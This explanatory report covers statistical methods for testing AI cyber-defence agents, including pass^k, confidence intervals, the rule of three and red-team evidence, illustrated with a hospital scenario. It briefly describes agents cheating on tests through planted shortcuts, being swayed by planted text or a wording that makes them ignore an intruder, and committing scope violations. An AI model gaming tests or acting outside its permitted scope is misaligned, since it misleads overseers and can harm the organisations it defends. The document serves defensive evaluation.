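| Believes planted text or decoys | Expert red-teaming that adapts to the agent | Break rate, and the harm each success allows |
| Cheats on the test | Tasks with planted shortcuts, plus a review of the logs | Share of runs with an attempt |
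| Fails on an unfamiliar network | Transfer test that changes one feature at a time | Loss compared with the original network |

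## How many test runs are enough, and which numbers should decide?

After choosing its tests, the hospital has to decide how many times to run them and what result is good enough. A single success proves that an agent can do a task, but not that it will do it next time. Attacking and defending agents need different measures, because an attacker may need only one success while a defender has to keep succeeding.

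Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define three. If an agent has the same chance p of succeeding in each independent attempt at a task, then:

pass@1 (one attempt succeeds) = p

pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k (all k attempts succeed) = pᵏ

Pass@k, used earlier for repeated prompt injections, is suited to measuring what an attacker could achieve, and pass^k to assessing a defender. A defence agent that stops 90 per cent of intrusions has only a 35 per cent chance of stopping ten independent ones in a row (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35), so at least one gets through 65 per cent of the time.

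The same record can therefore look alarming or disappointing. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, an AISI range, in 6 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 60 per cent, it has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, which matters to someone worried about misuse. It has only a 22 per cent chance of succeeding in all three, which matters to a client buying three penetration tests. On a defended network, the chance of at least one success would probably be lower, since a failed attempt can alert the staff.

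### Consistency has to be measured task by task

Testers can't work out pass^k from an agent's average success rate, because agents find some tasks much easier than others. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and granting employees access to software, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of attempts. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, yet it did so on 47.5 per cent of the tasks.

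Kimi-K3's average was only 9 points lower, at 57.4 per cent, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on 17.6 per cent of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89 per cent of tasks at least once and 11 per cent every time. An owner can find the tasks that Opus 5 usually fails and give them to a person, but Qwen's failures are spread too widely for that.

Although these were not security tasks, the grading would suit a defence agent because it checked the final state of the company's records, including changes nobody had asked for. Many failed attempts had ended normally after actions that looked valid. Coding agents show a similar drop. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to solve a task in all three attempts rather than at least one.

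*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose far more than reliability, which the study measured by consistency, resistance to changed conditions and how well an agent's confidence predicted its success. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. The study did not test deliberate attacks, so a cyber agent needs further tests even if it does well on all these measures.

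### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

A success rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. The simplest version is:

interval = rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / runs)

A refinement called Wilson's method works better for small samples. It gives an interval of about 60 to 98 per cent for 9 successes in 10 runs, and about 83 to 94 per cent for 90 in 100.

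The simple formula breaks down when an agent never fails, because the interval shrinks to nothing, as if three clean runs had proved the agent perfect. Testers can ask instead how high the failure rate could be before a clean record became very unlikely. If an agent fails in a share p of runs, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

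The rule of three implies that an agent's true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent after 300 independent runs without a failure. At that rate, an agent that handles 1,000 alerts a day would fail about ten times a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Failures at that rate with 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 50 a day |
| 1% | 299 | 10 a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 a day |
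| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 every ten days |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives figures for reinforcement-learning agents, using a looser standard of 90 per cent confidence. Showing that an agent fails less than 5 per cent of the time takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. Testers should set the number of runs in advance, because if they keep adding runs until the agent passes, a bad agent has more chances to pass by luck.

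Many results for cyber agents come from far fewer runs. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. The five models that stayed in scope in AISI's July exercise averaged nine runs each. Nine runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate as high as 28 per cent, which is above Claude Mythos 5's 21 per cent.

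Cost is the obvious reason for small samples. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 and 15.4 hours per solve, 299 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $50,000 and take a total of about 4,600 hours, though testers could do many runs at once.

The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects in a trial before trusting a report that there were none. If the hospital's monitor catches only half of the runs with a scope violation, 300 runs with no detected violation rule out only rates above 2 per cent, instead of above 1 per cent.

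### When 300 runs are worth only 30

Suppose the hospital tests its agent on 30 simulated incidents, ten times each, and sees no failures. If the agent tends to handle a given incident the same way every time, the 300 runs provide little more information than 30 would. The rule of three then puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 10 per cent (3/30), rather than the 1 per cent (3/300) that 300 independent runs would give.

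Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N attempts at each:

variance of the average = (T + R / N) / M

T is how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and R is the average of p × (1 − p), the randomness within a task. More attempts shrink only the second part. Suppose an agent's success rate averages 70 per cent and varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, so that T is 0.09 and R is 0.12. The standard error, the square root of the variance, depends heavily on how the testers spread their runs:

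| Test plan | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 10 attempts each | 300 | 5.8 points |
| 30 tasks, 100 attempts each | 3,000 | 5.5 points |
| 300 tasks, 1 attempt each | 300 | 2.6 points |

Using ten times as many tasks halves the error without adding runs, whereas making ten times as many attempts at the same tasks hardly reduces it. This may be why Seah and colleagues saw uncertainty level off after about five attempts per task. Testers still need some repeats to measure consistency, so a sensible plan has many different incidents and a few attempts at each. CAISI warns that some ways of calculating benchmark scores produce invalid estimates of uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) offers statistical models that divide the variance by source and estimate how hard each task is.

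### An adversary does not pick cases at random

The rule of three applies to deployment only if real cases resemble a random draw from the test cases, but an attacker looks for the case that fails. Suppose one wording in 10,000 persuades the hospital's agent to ignore an intruder. A test with 300 random wordings would miss it 97 per cent of the time, but an attacker who found it could use it in every attack. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes the same point about defensive mistakes in general, which opponents look for and reuse.

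Better attacks are therefore worth more than additional random ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures a clean result by how far it should shift the odds that a system is risky:

change in odds = ((1 − failure rate if risky) / (1 − failure rate if acceptable))ⁿ

Suppose a risky agent fails 1 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 0.5 per cent. After 520 tests without a failure, the odds that the agent is the risky kind fall about 14-fold. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same result reduces the odds by less than a quarter. If failures are rare enough, no practical number of passive tests would help.

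A red team that breaks 90 per cent of risky agents and 10 per cent of acceptable ones would do much better. If it never managed to break an agent, the odds that the agent is risky would fall by a factor of nine. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and measuring them for a real red team would be hard. The hospital could begin by having the team attack an agent with a known weakness. If the team can't find that weakness, its failure to break the hospital's own agent is very weak evidence that the agent is acceptable.

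### A scorecard for two defence agents

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two defence agents. It sets its limits first, runs each agent on 300 different simulated incidents, and then gives an adaptive red team 100 attempts against each. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Hospital's limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents handled successfully | At least 80% | 94% | 87% |
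| Runs with a wrong containment action | At most 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Average service lost per incident | At most 2 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Runs with a scope violation | None | 3 | 0 |
| Worst-case loss (tail risk, worst 5% of runs) | At most 8 hours | 19 hours | 5 hours |
| Success against the red team | At least 60% | 38% | 71% |

Agent A has the better average on all three everyday measures. With Agent A, the hospital loses only about ten minutes of service in most incidents, but an average of 19 hours in the 15 worst runs. Agent A also fails most of the time against someone who studies it. Agent B is the safer choice, even though it handles fewer ordinary incidents.

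The hospital should still be careful with B's figures. B's wrong-action rate of 4 per cent could plausibly be as high as 7, so the hospital needs more runs to show that B meets the limit. B had no scope violations in testing, but its true violation rate could still be 1 per cent. The difference between A's three violations and B's none could also be luck, because if both agents were equally prone to violations, all three would occur in A's runs one time in eight. The hospital would learn more from reading what A did in those three runs. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap in the red-team results, which was 38 versus 71 successes in 100.

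Combining everything into one score would hide these differences. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, arguing that an average can conceal rare catastrophes. Their separate safety score has a milder version of the same problem:

safety = 1 − chance of a violation × average severity of violations

An agent that commits the most severe kind of violation in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 4 per cent of tasks. A hospital would not regard them as equally safe, so the scorecard needs a separate limit on the worst cases.

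### Who has published a threshold?

Older safety-critical industries publish numerical safety targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an industrial standard whose strictest level requires a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000. Showing by testing alone that an agent meets the industrial requirement would take about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure. For failures that rare, the hospital would do better to rely on barriers, such as denying the agent permission to shut down life-support systems.

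Cyber agents have no comparable agreed pass mark, partly because there is no agreed test. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys power systems, autonomous vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks, and finds no standardised way of evaluating trust in agents in any of them. It proposes working towards graded certification like that in aviation.

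NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, says consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalizing a result beyond what the test covered. This guidance is about how to report a score, so a hospital would still have to decide which score is good enough.

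AI laboratories' published safety frameworks contain thresholds mostly for dangerous skills, such as a level of hacking ability that calls for stronger safeguards. These thresholds help a laboratory decide how to release a model, but they don't specify how often a hospital's defence agent may isolate the wrong server.

Security agencies have instead set limits on where to use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The US National Security Agency, a co-author and part of the defence department, described the guidance as focusing on critical infrastructure and the defence sector, according to TechInformed. Read strictly, the advice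 would keep an agent off the hospital's appointment server however well it did in tests.

### Giving an agent more autonomy in stages

According to TechInformed, the agencies advise starting an agent on low-risk tasks before expanding its autonomy. Ghanem provides a more detailed scheme, with five levels that describe what an agent may do without a person, regardless of its ability.

| Level | Who acts | Example |
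|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person acts, perhaps using information from the agent | – |
| 1 | The agent proposes, and a person decides and acts | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
| 2 | The agent acts after a person approves that action | Attacking a live system in a penetration test |
| 3 | The agent acts within limits set in advance, and a person can stop it | Blocking an address, with the block expiring automatically |
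| 4 | The agent acts alone, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all | Sorting and ranking alerts |

The highest level allowed depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone can undo it, how quickly the decision is needed, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can influence what the agent sees. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of these. Isolating a live machine belongs at level 3 if the organisation has tested automatic restoration, and at level 2 if it hasn't. An attack agent may run exploits on a sealed copy of a network at level 3, but needs approval for each live target.

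Ghanem deliberately leaves the cut-offs between "low" and "high" to the owner. That makes the scheme easy to adopt, but two hospitals could apply it to the same agent and reach opposite decisions.

Each stage can provide evidence for the next. At 1,000 alerts a day, an agent at level 1 makes 30,000 recommendations in a month. If staff investigated a random sample of 300 and found no mistakes, they could rule out an error rate much above 1 per cent for alerts like those. They would have to find out what actually caused each alert, which is slow work. The sample might also contain no real attacks, so the hospital would need to test the agent on staged attacks too before letting it act on its own.

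### Retesting after an update

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that was tested. Jackson and Khan, writing for Canada's Vector Institute, argue that every model update changes the risk. GPT-6 Astra's record in AISI's simulations suggests that an upgrade can make an agent's behaviour worse. If the hospital changes its agent's model, the 300 clean runs no longer apply to the agent it is using.

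An agent's average score can rise even when a new version fails at tasks the old one handled. Suppose the old version handled 90 of 100 test incidents and the new one handles 91. The new version may have fixed eight of the old failures and introduced seven new ones, perhaps including the ransomware attack that the hospital fears most. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends paired tests, which compare two versions on the same tasks. Testers run each task several times with each version and compare the number of successes. A drop from five successes in five attempts to two in five is then recorded as a decline, even though the agent still sometimes succeeds.

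Jackson and Khan run automated checks every night to catch faults introduced by new models, instructions or tools. They also hide some tests from the developers, because fixing an agent one failed test at a time can produce an agent that has only learned to pass those tests. Ghanem wants the owner, not the technical team, to approve replacing a model.

A small organisation may not be able to repeat every test after every update. It could fix the model version where the provider allows it, run a short paired test after minor changes, and, after a major upgrade, return the agent to a lower level of autonomy until it passes the full set of tests.

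### Should deployment wait for strong evidence?

There is a case for waiting because a defence agent can do serious harm and nobody yet knows how often it will. Most buyers can't do enough test runs to rule out rare failures, and the agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks makes sense given that uncertainty.

One argument against long trials is that attackers will keep improving in the meantime. Ghanem counts delay that helps the adversary as a reason for allowing more autonomy. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task attack agents can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, a hospital that spends a year on trials will face agents that can complete tasks almost six times as long as when it started. Much of its evidence would also be about a model that the supplier had since replaced.

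This is a good argument against waiting for near-certainty, but it doesn't justify using an agent that does more harm than having no defence, as every agent did against Nyberg and colleagues' focused attacker. An agent has to improve on the hospital's present defence, including its staff, and the urgency of the threat is not evidence that it does.

The hospital can also decide separately for each type of action. It could let the agent rank alerts now and block suspicious addresses for an hour at a time, since a wrong block would soon expire. It should wait for much stronger evidence before letting the agent wipe a machine, which may destroy records that nobody can recover. Isolating the appointment server falls between the two, and the hospital might reasonably accept weaker evidence for it at night, when no receptionists are at work and no analyst is awake, than at nine in the morning.
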